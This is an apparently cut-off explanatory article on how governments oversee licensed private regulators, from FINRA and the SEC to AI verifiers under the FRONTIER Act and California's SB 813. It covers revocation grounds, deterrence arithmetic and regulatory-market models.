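# Government oversight powers over licensed private AI regulators

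## Private regulators and the public agencies that oversee them

A private regulator is a non-government body that sets or checks rules for an industry under powers a government has given it. The arrangement is old and common. In the United States, private bodies regulate stockbrokers, write reliability standards for the power grid, and accredit hospitals and colleges. In the European Union, private companies decide whether many medical devices meet the legal requirements for sale. Each body works under a license, which the law may call a registration, recognition or designation. Its parent agency is the public agency that grants the license and oversees how the body uses it. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* quotes testimony by the law professor Onnig Dombalagian, who listed three practical reasons for governments to delegate: the industry knows its own markets, has an interest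 in its reputation, and can be made to pay for its own regulation through fees.

Under several recent AI laws and bills, private organizations licensed by the government would check whether frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are managing catastrophic risk. A license alone does not keep these organizations strict or competent, so the quality of their checks depends a good deal on the powers the government keeps after licensing them.

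### A broker, FINRA and the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit organization that regulates more than 3,300 US brokerages. It writes rules for them, examines them and punishes breaches. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), meaning a private regulator made up of, or funded by, the firms it regulates. A brokerage that deals with the public must belong to a registered securities association, and, as the GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) notes, FINRA is the only one for the general securities industry. FINRA says it examines every member at least once every four years, and riskier ones as often as annually. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions, 4 expulsions of firms and 182 bars on individuals for 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA.

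The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Robbi J. Jones* (2025) follows Kipling Jones & Co., a small Houston brokerage, through this system. US rules require a brokerage to hold a minimum amount of capital in assets that it can quickly turn into cash, and an asset pledged as collateral for a loan does not count. In 2011 the firm's owner, Robbi Jones, took out a personal bank loan, used it to buy a $70,000 certificate of deposit from the same bank, and pledged the certificate as collateral for the loan. The firm counted the certificate as capital anyway. In March 2014, after the loan had expired unpaid, the bank used the certificate to pay it off. The firm kept reporting the certificate as an asset until December.

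FINRA began a scheduled examination that November and asked for proof of the balance. Jones sent paperwork for a different certificate, denied under questioning that she had pledged either one, and falsely told an examiner that her mother had died. FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint in 2017. After a five-day hearing, a FINRA panel fined the firm $38,000. It also fined and suspended Jones, but permanently barred her only from supervisory roles. She and the firm appealed to FINRA's internal appeals body, the National Adjudicatory Council, which left the firm's fine unchanged and raised Jones's penalty to a complete bar from working with any FINRA member.

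FINRA, a private body, had done all the examining, charging and sentencing before the case went to the SEC, a public agency. The SEC reviews such cases afresh, asking whether the conduct took place, whether it broke the rules, and whether the rules fit the purposes of the securities laws. Jones had contested only her penalties, but the SEC also checked the evidence for the violations. In November 2025, nearly five years after receiving the appeal, it upheld everything. Jones and the firm have since gone to a federal appeals court. In its May 2026 report of disciplinary actions, FINRA (2026) listed the fine as on hold and the bars as in force.

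Other US industries have similar pairs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid and can penalize utilities that breach them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting frauds, answers to the SEC and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) sets safety and anti-doping rules for thoroughbred racing, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must approve those rules before they take effect.

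### Single regulators and competing certifiers

FINRA and NERC each write rules for a whole industry and punish those who break them. Neither has a competitor, so a brokerage that dislikes FINRA's decisions cannot switch to another private regulator.

Competing certifiers check firms against a standard, and each firm chooses and pays its own certifier. Audit firms are the most familiar example. Others include hospital and college accreditors and the EU's notified bodies, which member states designate to assess products such as medical devices. AI verifiers, called independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813, are also competing certifiers. They are private bodies that assess AI developers under a license or designation.

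A parent agency can close one certifier out of ten because the other nine will take over its clients, but closing an industry's only regulator leaves the industry without one. But a certifier, unlike a single regulator, can lose clients by being strict. Some industries use both types, with one overseeing the other. For example, a listed company picks and pays its auditor, the PCAOB inspects the auditor, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB.

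### Drift, and the powers a government can keep

Drift is a private regulator's movement away from the public goal it was licensed to serve. It takes three forms.

One form of drift is leniency toward the regulated, as when an auditor signs doubtful accounts to keep a client. Another occurs when methods slowly become outdated. A verifier can drift this way without bad faith, by running last year's tests on this year's models. The third is overreach or self-dealing, where the body makes rules outside its remit, punishes too harshly or spends its income on itself. In July 2025 the SEC overturned a bar that FINRA had imposed on a broker over test-taking, and ThinkAdvisor's *In Rare Move, SEC Overturns a FINRA Bar Over Test-Taking* (2025) reported that the commissioners called the penalty "excessive". Such penalties would amount to drift only if they became a habit.

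In 2010, Congress told its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to evaluate the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years and listed ten topics to cover. The topics include all three forms. One is the hiring of former FINRA employees by the firms FINRA regulates, which bears on leniency. Two more are the expertise of FINRA's examiners and the effectiveness of its rules. Executive pay, conflicts of interest and the use of FINRA's funds are also on the list.

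Against drift, a government can give a parent agency six kinds of power:

- It can approve a private regulator's rules, reject them, rewrite them, or remand them, which means sending them back for another attempt.
- It can inspect how well the private regulator enforces, in part by re-inspection, a fresh check of a firm that the private regulator has already checked.
- It can review individual decisions, as the SEC did with Jones's bar.
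- It can choose the members of the board and remove them.
- It can control who pays the private regulator and how much.
- It can penalize the private regulator, suspend it or take away its license.

An agency may hold different oversight powers over private regulators that look alike. The SEC, for instance, appoints the PCAOB's board but not FINRA's.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

These powers are of little use to an agency that does not know drift is happening. In a 1984 article on how Congress watches federal agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of finding out. In a police patrol, the overseer examines a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative, hoping to catch or deter violations. With a fire alarm, the overseer sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and steps in when somebody does.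 McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, which take less of their time and point them to the problems voters care about.

FINRA relies on both patrols and alarms to watch brokers. A patrol caught Jones, whose firm was due for an examination. The case of Charles Burford, a Texas broker, came to light through something closer to an alarm. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Charles Scott Burford* (2025) describes how he traded and moved money in a dead customer's account for more than two years, at the widow's request and against his firm's procedures. He told the firm only after the customer's daughter had challenged the will and her lawyer had warned him that the firm could be liable. FINRA fined him $10,000 and suspended him for six months, the SEC upheld the penalties, and the Fifth Circuit denied his petition in *Burford v. SEC* (2026). Sometimes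 both methods contribute to a case. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes how a routine examination and investor complaints together exposed a bond offering that had false statements in its documents and had taken in $130,000 from four investors. Investors sent FINRA 11,908 complaints in 2024.

One level up, the SEC oversees FINRA in the same two ways. According to the GAO, the SEC opened 21 inspections of FINRA's programs in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, choosing topics through an annual review of risks, and it also follows up on tips, complaints and referrals. The two methods can overlap, because one inspection can prompt another. When the SEC re-inspects a brokerage that FINRA has examined, it is usually because another SEC team visited the same brokerage and reported a problem that FINRA may have missed.

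Fire-alarm oversight, in which an agency responds to complaints, depends on people who can notice a failure. Investors who have lost money know it and have every reason to complain. But hardly anyone outside an AI developer can tell that a verifier has passed a model it should have failed, at least until something goes badly wrong, when complaints come too late to prevent the harm. AI oversight therefore probably has to rely more on patrols, in which the agency routinely checks verifiers' work itself, and the useful complaints will come from employees and rival verifiers more than from the public.

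### Regulatory markets

The best-known design for private regulation of AI is called regulatory markets. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) as an alternative to industry self-regulation, and revised it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper came out. He now works at Anthropic, a company that he co-founded and that the design would regulate.

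The proposal for licensed private regulators responds to two problems. The first, called the technical deficit, is that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a demand such as "be fair" or "be safe" into requirements that an engineer can test. The second, the democratic deficit, arises because governments usually leave the detail to industry standards bodies, where unelected experts, most of them employees of the companies concerned, settle questions of value. Under the proposal, the government decides what outcomes regulation must achieve, and private regulators, for-profit or non-profit, work out how to achieve them and apply for licenses. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. The private regulator can set requirements, monitor its clients and, with government authorization, fine them. It competes for business as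 a certifier does, but has some of the powers of a body like FINRA.

The required outcomes can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they serve the public goal, because a regulator that misses the required outcome loses its license. The design therefore depends on the government being able to tell whether a regulator is meeting the standard. If it cannot, the cheapest way for a regulator to compete is to check less.

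Some outcomes are easier for an agency to measure than others. With self-driving cars, it can count the crashes among each regulator's clients and compare. Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier AI is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, which one hopes will never happen, so the agency would have no incidents to count. They propose that the government set a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license these companies on a general principle, roughly that their work justifies high confidence that the model does not significantly help non-state actors produce such weapons. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means, review the companies fairly often at first, and add more specific requirements or metrics as knowledge grew. This is a reasonable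 way to begin, but it is closer to having experts judge a company's methods than to having the government measure results, which was the original appeal of the approach.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government must set outcomes, license private regulators, audit them continuously, and be ready to restrict, suspend or revoke their licenses. It must also keep the market competitive, perhaps by capping any one regulator's share and making it easy for developers to switch. It must fund this work and hire people who understand the technology, though Hadfield and Clark expect this to cost less than direct regulation because an agency might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They also expect rival regulators to report one another for cheating. As cautionary examples, they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government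 oversight, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed repeated official warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, which draws on an April 2024 workshop of 33 experts, reports that governments still need clearer goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and working systems for licensing. It recommends pilot projects to test the approach.

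The small number of AI developers and private regulators may be the harder problem. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, because each private regulator needs several clients and a real chance of losing some. Frontier AI is close to that case. A government with two licensed private regulators and a handful of developers will be reluctant to revoke either license, and the private regulators will know this.

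## What current AI laws and bills let governments do to private verifiers

The two most detailed texts on AI verifiers are the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed, and SB 813, a California law whose main rules are not due until 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a state designation but doesn't require anyone to hire them. This difference affects how much power the government has over verifiers, because a federal verifier without a license would lose the work that the law creates for it, while a California auditor could keep auditing without a designation.

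### Who must hire a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) lead the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. The bill is one part of an earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would make the Department of Commerce the parent agency, acting through an Under Secretary for AI Security appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

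The bill requires only "very large" developers of frontier models to hire a verifier. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that trains one counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and as "very large" if they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them, so a smaller company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would not have to hire a verifier until Congress changed the law.

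Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, no developer would have to hire a verifier.

Large developers, including the very large ones, must also pay a third party for a yearly compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own frontier AI framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it. A verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The compliance auditor needs only "demonstrated competence", not a license. The Under Secretary receives the auditor's report, but the bill includes no way to approve the auditor's methods or stop it from working.

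Verifiers would judge developers against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its safeguards are strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Models that a company uses only internally count too. Because the standard weighs benefits against risks, competent verifiers could disagree with each other or with the Under Secretary about the same model.

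### The plan and the license

License applicants must submit a plan that describes the benchmarks, metrics and methods they will use, how they will prescribe corrective action and check that a developer has taken it, and how they will update their methods as models and companies change. The plan must also list any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work.

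Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Taken literally, the second condition is impossible for any verifier to meet, because verifiers can only recommend changes. Section 5, the part of the bill on verification, requires developers to answer the recommendations in writing but not to carry them out. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, by contrast, could impose requirements and fines.

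The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for assessments, which would bind every verifier whatever its plan contained, and could consult expert panels about particular risks before granting or revoking a license. Together these powers give the agency a good deal of control over methods at the start, but it has less later. The license has no expiry date, so the agency would not automatically review the plan again, and the bill has no procedure for amending an accepted plan. The Under Secretary could fill both gaps by regulation, because the bill allows any further rules that are reasonably necessary to run the licensing system.

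### Reports, files and repeat assessments

Each verifier decides how often to report on its client, but must do so at least every six months. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, although the bill doesn't stop it from showing the developer a draft first. The report must describe the verifier's methods, any limits on its access, the weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. The verifier's lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations.

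A developer that received a report on March 1 would have until March 15 to tell the verifier in writing what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. By March 31, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the opinion, the main findings and its framework, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

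Between reports, the verifier must also give notice within seven days of concluding that new information or a change in a model means an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model.

Developers must give their verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. The government's access is narrower. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. The developer and the verifier must both keep these for at least five years. But section 5 does not give the Under Secretary the verifier's right to question a developer's staff or test its systems.

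The Under Secretary may, however, require a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or a verifier to prepare an extra report, at any time. This may be done to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections, or to follow up on a significant change in risk, such as after a serious incident. This is the closest the bill comes to re-inspection, but the evidence would still come from a private assessment rather than a government one. The bill also does not require a different verifier to do the work, and an agency would learn much less from the original verifier checking its own findings than from a rival checking them.

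The bill relies less on fire-alarm oversight, in which third parties alert the government to problems. Members of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a developer losing control of a model, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive verifiers' reports, but neither route is designed for complaints about a verifier. The bill has no special channel for a verifier's employees or competitors to report poor work, and it doesn't protect employees who do so from retaliation.

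### Six grounds for revocation

The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to write regulations under which any one of six findings would require the agency to revoke a verifier's license:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
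- Models that it verified fail to reach, or have failed to reach, acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
- Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5.

Of the grounds for revoking a verifier's license, failure of a verified model is the closest to the regulatory-markets idea that a private regulator should answer for outcomes. The Under Secretary only has to find that the model's safeguards fall short, so a verifier could lose its license even if it worked carefully and in good faith and nobody was hurt.

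The verifier has one defense. Suppose it reports that a model's safeguards against weapons misuse are too weak and recommends changes that would fix them, but the developer ignores the advice and the Under Secretary later finds the model inadequate. The verifier keeps its license if it can prove that the developer's inaction caused the failure and that no flaw in its own work did. It would have no defense if it had missed the weakness or recommended too little. This gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses in writing. It might also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which could make the serious ones hard for a developer or an official to pick out.

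The grounds for removal cover two of the three forms of drift fairly well. Loss of independence bears on leniency, and obsolete methods are a separate ground, so the agency could remove even an honest verifier that used them. The grounds cover overreach and self-dealing less well. A verifier that made needless demands or overcharged its clients would risk removal only if it also broke its plan, the regulations or some duty in section 5.

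The last ground is unusually severe because it has no exception for minor breaches. On a literal reading, a verifier would have to lose its license for filing a report a day late. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action or loss of license is mandatory, and those rules could allow a milder penalty. As the bill stands, the Under Secretary's discretion lies mostly in deciding whether to make a finding.

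### No fines for verifiers, and little risk of lawsuits

Section 5 forbids a verifier to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material in a report, but sets no fine for doing so. The same section lets a court fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, for breaches such as failing to hire a verifier or denying it access. Section 4, on transparency, penalizes only developers. Under Section 8, people who break an emergency order face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is willful. These penalties could apply to a verifier only if it knowingly took part in what the order prohibited. A verifier that lied to the Under Secretary could still be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements. The only sanction the bill specifies for ordinary poor work is revocation.

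Private lawsuits would add little, because a verifier that held a license when it assessed a model would be immune from federal and state claims for losses arising from that model's catastrophic risks. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that suffered $2 billion in property damage could not sue the verifier even if the misconduct was deliberate. As a matter of law, a verifier that acted consistently with its obligations and the government's rules cannot have committed willful misconduct.

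There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability, because a small testing organization could not pay the damages from a catastrophe and might refuse the work if it had to. But the immunity removes an incentive to be careful that many other professionals have, and it leaves the Under Secretary as nearly the only party able to penalize a negligent verifier.

### The yearly GAO report and the bill's progress

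The GAO would report to Congress each year on the market for verifiers. It would count the licensed verifiers, judge whether they could meet demand, identify barriers to entry, and evaluate how independent they were from the AI industry. Unlike the GAO's reviews of how the SEC oversees FINRA, this report would not have to cover how well the Under Secretary oversaw verifiers or how good the verifiers' assessments were.

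Fathom, an advocacy group that favors independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. The bill allows several verifiers to hold licenses but has few other measures to make them compete on quality. For example, it doesn't cap a verifier's market share or require a developer to explain why it switched verifiers. A developer unhappy with a strict report could switch to another licensed verifier.

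The bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and, as of early September, showed no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced an appeal to the House leadership on September 16. A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

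In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were reportedly negotiating a separate bipartisan bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

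### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. McNerney presented the bill as a response to federal inaction, saying in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. His office had earlier described the scheme as voluntary and flexible.

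The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes California's Government Operations Agency the parent agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must set out what auditors have to submit to become independent verification organizations, the criteria for choosing them, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must show their qualifications, describe their proposed benchmarks and methods, and supply any documents the agency needs to check their claims. The agency must consider their technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. It must also review its criteria regularly so that outdated requirements do not remain in force.

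To help shape those criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. This brings in people who understand the technology, but it may also give the industry influence over the standards for its own auditors. Including competitors may limit that risk where their interests differ, but it will help less where every developer would prefer an easier audit.

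SB 813 requires the agency's procedures for suspending and terminating verifiers to provide for considering failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. The agency must also consider any conduct that reasonably calls a verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. The list is broad enough to cover careless work, but it does not require the agency to act. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 813 expressly provides for suspension, which gives the agency an option short of removal. The bill does not make the failure of a verified model a ground for suspension or termination.

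Under SB 813, a designated verifier must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, any changes to its application, and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. The first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation. The verifier may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the redacted information for five years. The bill does not expressly let the agency see that information or inspect the verifier's audit files. The agency could therefore learn that a verifier had changed its testing methods without being able to see how it had applied them to a particular model.

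SB 813 is more specific than section 5 of the FRONTIER Act about how verifiers are paid. A California verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates, and the fee may not depend on the result. The federal bill bans result-based fees for compliance auditors, but for verifiers it leaves the details to regulations on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding.

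SB 813 does not require developers in California to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or release a model. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An audit therefore does not give a developer immunity, though the developer might still want one to reassure customers or as evidence of reasonable care. This limited legal weight reduces the damage a lax verifier can do, but it also reduces demand for a designation, which weakens the agency's leverage over verifiers that have one.

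An earlier version of the law would have set up an AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. The commission would have published both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced safety standards, and could have suspended or terminated auditors' registration. The final law creates a smaller system and gives the work to an existing agency.

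On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The registry is for AI auditors in general, while an SB 813 designation recognizes an auditor's expertise in assessing risk. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments. The headline overstates SB 813, which does not require any company to undergo an audit.

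### Other states, Ball's proposal and Anthropic's draft

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Ohio's HB 628 and Connecticut's HB 5222 are related proposals. Virginia chose to study the subject first, and its report is due on November 1, 2026.

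Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that place new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits for catastrophic risk. This appears to cover the Illinois audit requirement, but probably not SB 813, because that bill places no obligation on developers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, proposes a more generous bargain for developers. A government body would license private organizations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models, but would lose that protection if they broke the standards. The government would periodically audit the private organizations and decide whether to renew their licenses,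 and it could revoke the license of one that ignored violations. The FRONTIER Act has no routine renewal, and it would shield the verifier from lawsuits rather than the developer. A lax certifier could do particular harm under Ball's scheme because its certificate would take away some victims' right to sue.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government less control over evaluators than the FRONTIER Act would. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Evaluators would register with the government but would not need a license. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would use licensing to judge a verifier's methods and independence before it starts work. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a temporary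 order without going to court first. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### The powers compared

The table compares the two kinds of private checker in the FRONTIER Act with California's designated verifiers. "None" means the text gives the parent agency no express power of that kind, though later regulations might add one.

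| Power | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditors | California SB 813: designated verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving rules or methods | Approves each applicant's plan and sets minimum requirements for assessments; no procedure for amending a plan | None | Considers proposed methods and publishes criteria for designation |
| Inspection | Reports at least every six months, unredacted files on request, extra assessments at any time; no right to test models itself | Receives the yearly audit report; no access to the auditor's files | Yearly report, which the verifier may redact; no express access to audit files |
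| Review of individual decisions | Can order an assessment to check findings; no appeal and no power to overturn them | None | None |
| Choosing or removing the board | None | None | None |
| Funding | Rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding; no control of fees or budgets | No financial ties to the developer and no fees that depend on results; no control of budgets | Market-rate fees that do not depend on results; no control of budgets |
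| Sanctions short of revocation | No fines or suspension; regulations may require corrective action | None | Suspension; no fines |
| Revocation | Required after any of six findings; the license has no expiry date | None, as there is no license | Termination, under procedures due by January 1, 2028; the designation has no expiry date |

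## Why a private regulator drifts and when oversight prevents it

Because AI developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier risks losing clients. Thorough testing also costs more than a superficial check. Verifiers therefore have a financial reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe.

The pressure to certify is greatest on a verifier that depends on a few clients. In *Private Governance*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman warned that if a verifier would go out of business unless it certified four labs out of five, it would find a way to certify them. He wanted the government to examine verifiers' finances closely enough to know that they could afford to refuse.

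FINRA cannot lose clients in this way. Lawfare lists mandatory membership and government oversight among the features that separate a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation. The Frontier Model Forum, to which every major frontier developer except xAI belongs, has neither. FINRA's members can still influence it because they pay its fees, share their expertise with it and may later hire its staff. A body in that position can favor its members without breaking any rule, for example by investigating slowly or writing rules that suit the largest of them. Because members cannot leave, it can also overcharge them or punish them too harshly.

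### When strictness pays

A simple calculation can illustrate how strong oversight has to be. Suppose a verifier cares only about money and is deciding whether to pass a model that it should fail. Passing the model brings a gain of g, made up of the fees it keeps and the testing costs it saves. The agency has a chance d of detecting the leniency and, once it has, a chance c of revoking the license. The license is worth V, the profit that the verifier expects from future licensed work. Strictness pays when:

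d × c × V ≥ g

If a licence is worth $100 million to the regulator (V) and leniency would earn it $4 million (g), the chance of detection (d) must be at least 4% to deter leniency when revocation is certain to follow. If the agency revokes the licence in only one in ten detected cases, d must be at least 40%. If it revokes in less than 4% of them, leniency is profitable even when the agency detects every case.

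A gain of $4 million may be too low an estimate for frontier AI. If a verifier has four clients, each accounting for a quarter of the license's value, and a strict report would permanently drive one away, the gain from leniency is $25 million and d × c must be at least 25%. An agency that revoked the license in only one of every ten cases it detected could not deter this verifier, even if it detected every lenient report.

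Mistakes by the agency also weaken deterrence. If the agency wrongly found leniency in 2% of strict assessments and revoked the license after every finding of leniency, a strict regulator could lose its license too, and d would have to rise from 4% to 6% in the $4 million example.

Professional pride and fear of a bad reputation make real verifiers stricter than the formula implies. An agency can also reduce g by changing who pays the verifier, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did. The agency could raise V by issuing fewer licenses, since each would bring in more business, but it would then have fewer verifiers to take over the clients of one it closed, which would probably lower c.

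### Why a smaller penalty can deter more

Revoking a verifier's license also hurts its clients, who need a replacement, and the agency, which loses part of the capacity it relies on. The damage could be worse under Dean Ball's proposal. According to a passage quoted in *Liability for misuse of models*, a LessWrong post, revoking a private body's license would end the protection from lawsuits for every company it covered. An agency might hesitate to revoke a license over one careless assessment.

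If the agency instead fined the verifier $20 million every time it detected leniency, each detected case would cost the verifier twice the $10 million average from revoking a $100 million license one time in ten. The agency would then need to detect only 20% of lenient assessments, half as many as before. The fine must still exceed the gain, because a verifier that makes $4 million from leniency would profit even if it paid a $3 million fine every time.

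The FRONTIER Act has no such fine. Its mandatory revocation doesn't guarantee that c is 100%, because an agency that fears the consequences can decline to make the required finding. With a single regulator such as FINRA, c is already close to zero, so the agency has to rely on smaller penalties and its other powers.

### When harm is rare and late

If an agency learns of leniency only when something goes wrong, d cannot be higher than the chance of an accident. Suppose a lenient assessment has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Even if revocation is certain to follow, the expected cost to the verifier is $100,000, far less than its $4 million gain.

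Delay makes this worse. At a discount rate of 10% a year, losing a $100 million license in ten years is equivalent to losing about $39 million today, so d would have to be more than 10% even if revocation were certain. After ten years, the people who did the assessment may also have left.

Making the verifier pay for the damage would not fully solve the problem, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wants insurers to take over the verifier's role, since an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the resulting claims. But Weil accepts that this works only for harms that private capital can cover. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a bill of that size would bankrupt an insurer. Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

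For catastrophic AI risk, the agency has to detect poor assessments before they lead to harm. It can look for weak tests, skipped steps and vulnerabilities that the verifier should have found. The FRONTIER Act allows this in principle, since its grounds for revocation do not require harm to have occurred.

### A game-theoretic model of regulatory markets

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets with 50 private regulators, 50 AI companies and a government that pays the regulators. The regulators and companies tend to copy more successful peers, and very occasionally try something new, rather than work out the best strategy in advance. The model calculates how much time the market spends in each pattern of behavior in the long run.

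Each regulator first chooses whether to invest in high-quality testing. In the main example, a high-quality regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a low-quality regulator never catches one. High-quality testing reduces the regulator's profit by 1 unit. The companies see the regulator's choice and then race in pairs to develop a new AI capability. A company that neglects safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of disaster, and if the regulator catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. A company can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when its regulator is high-quality.

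The government cannot see which regulators are high-quality, so a flat payment to all of them would change nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two other ways to pay:

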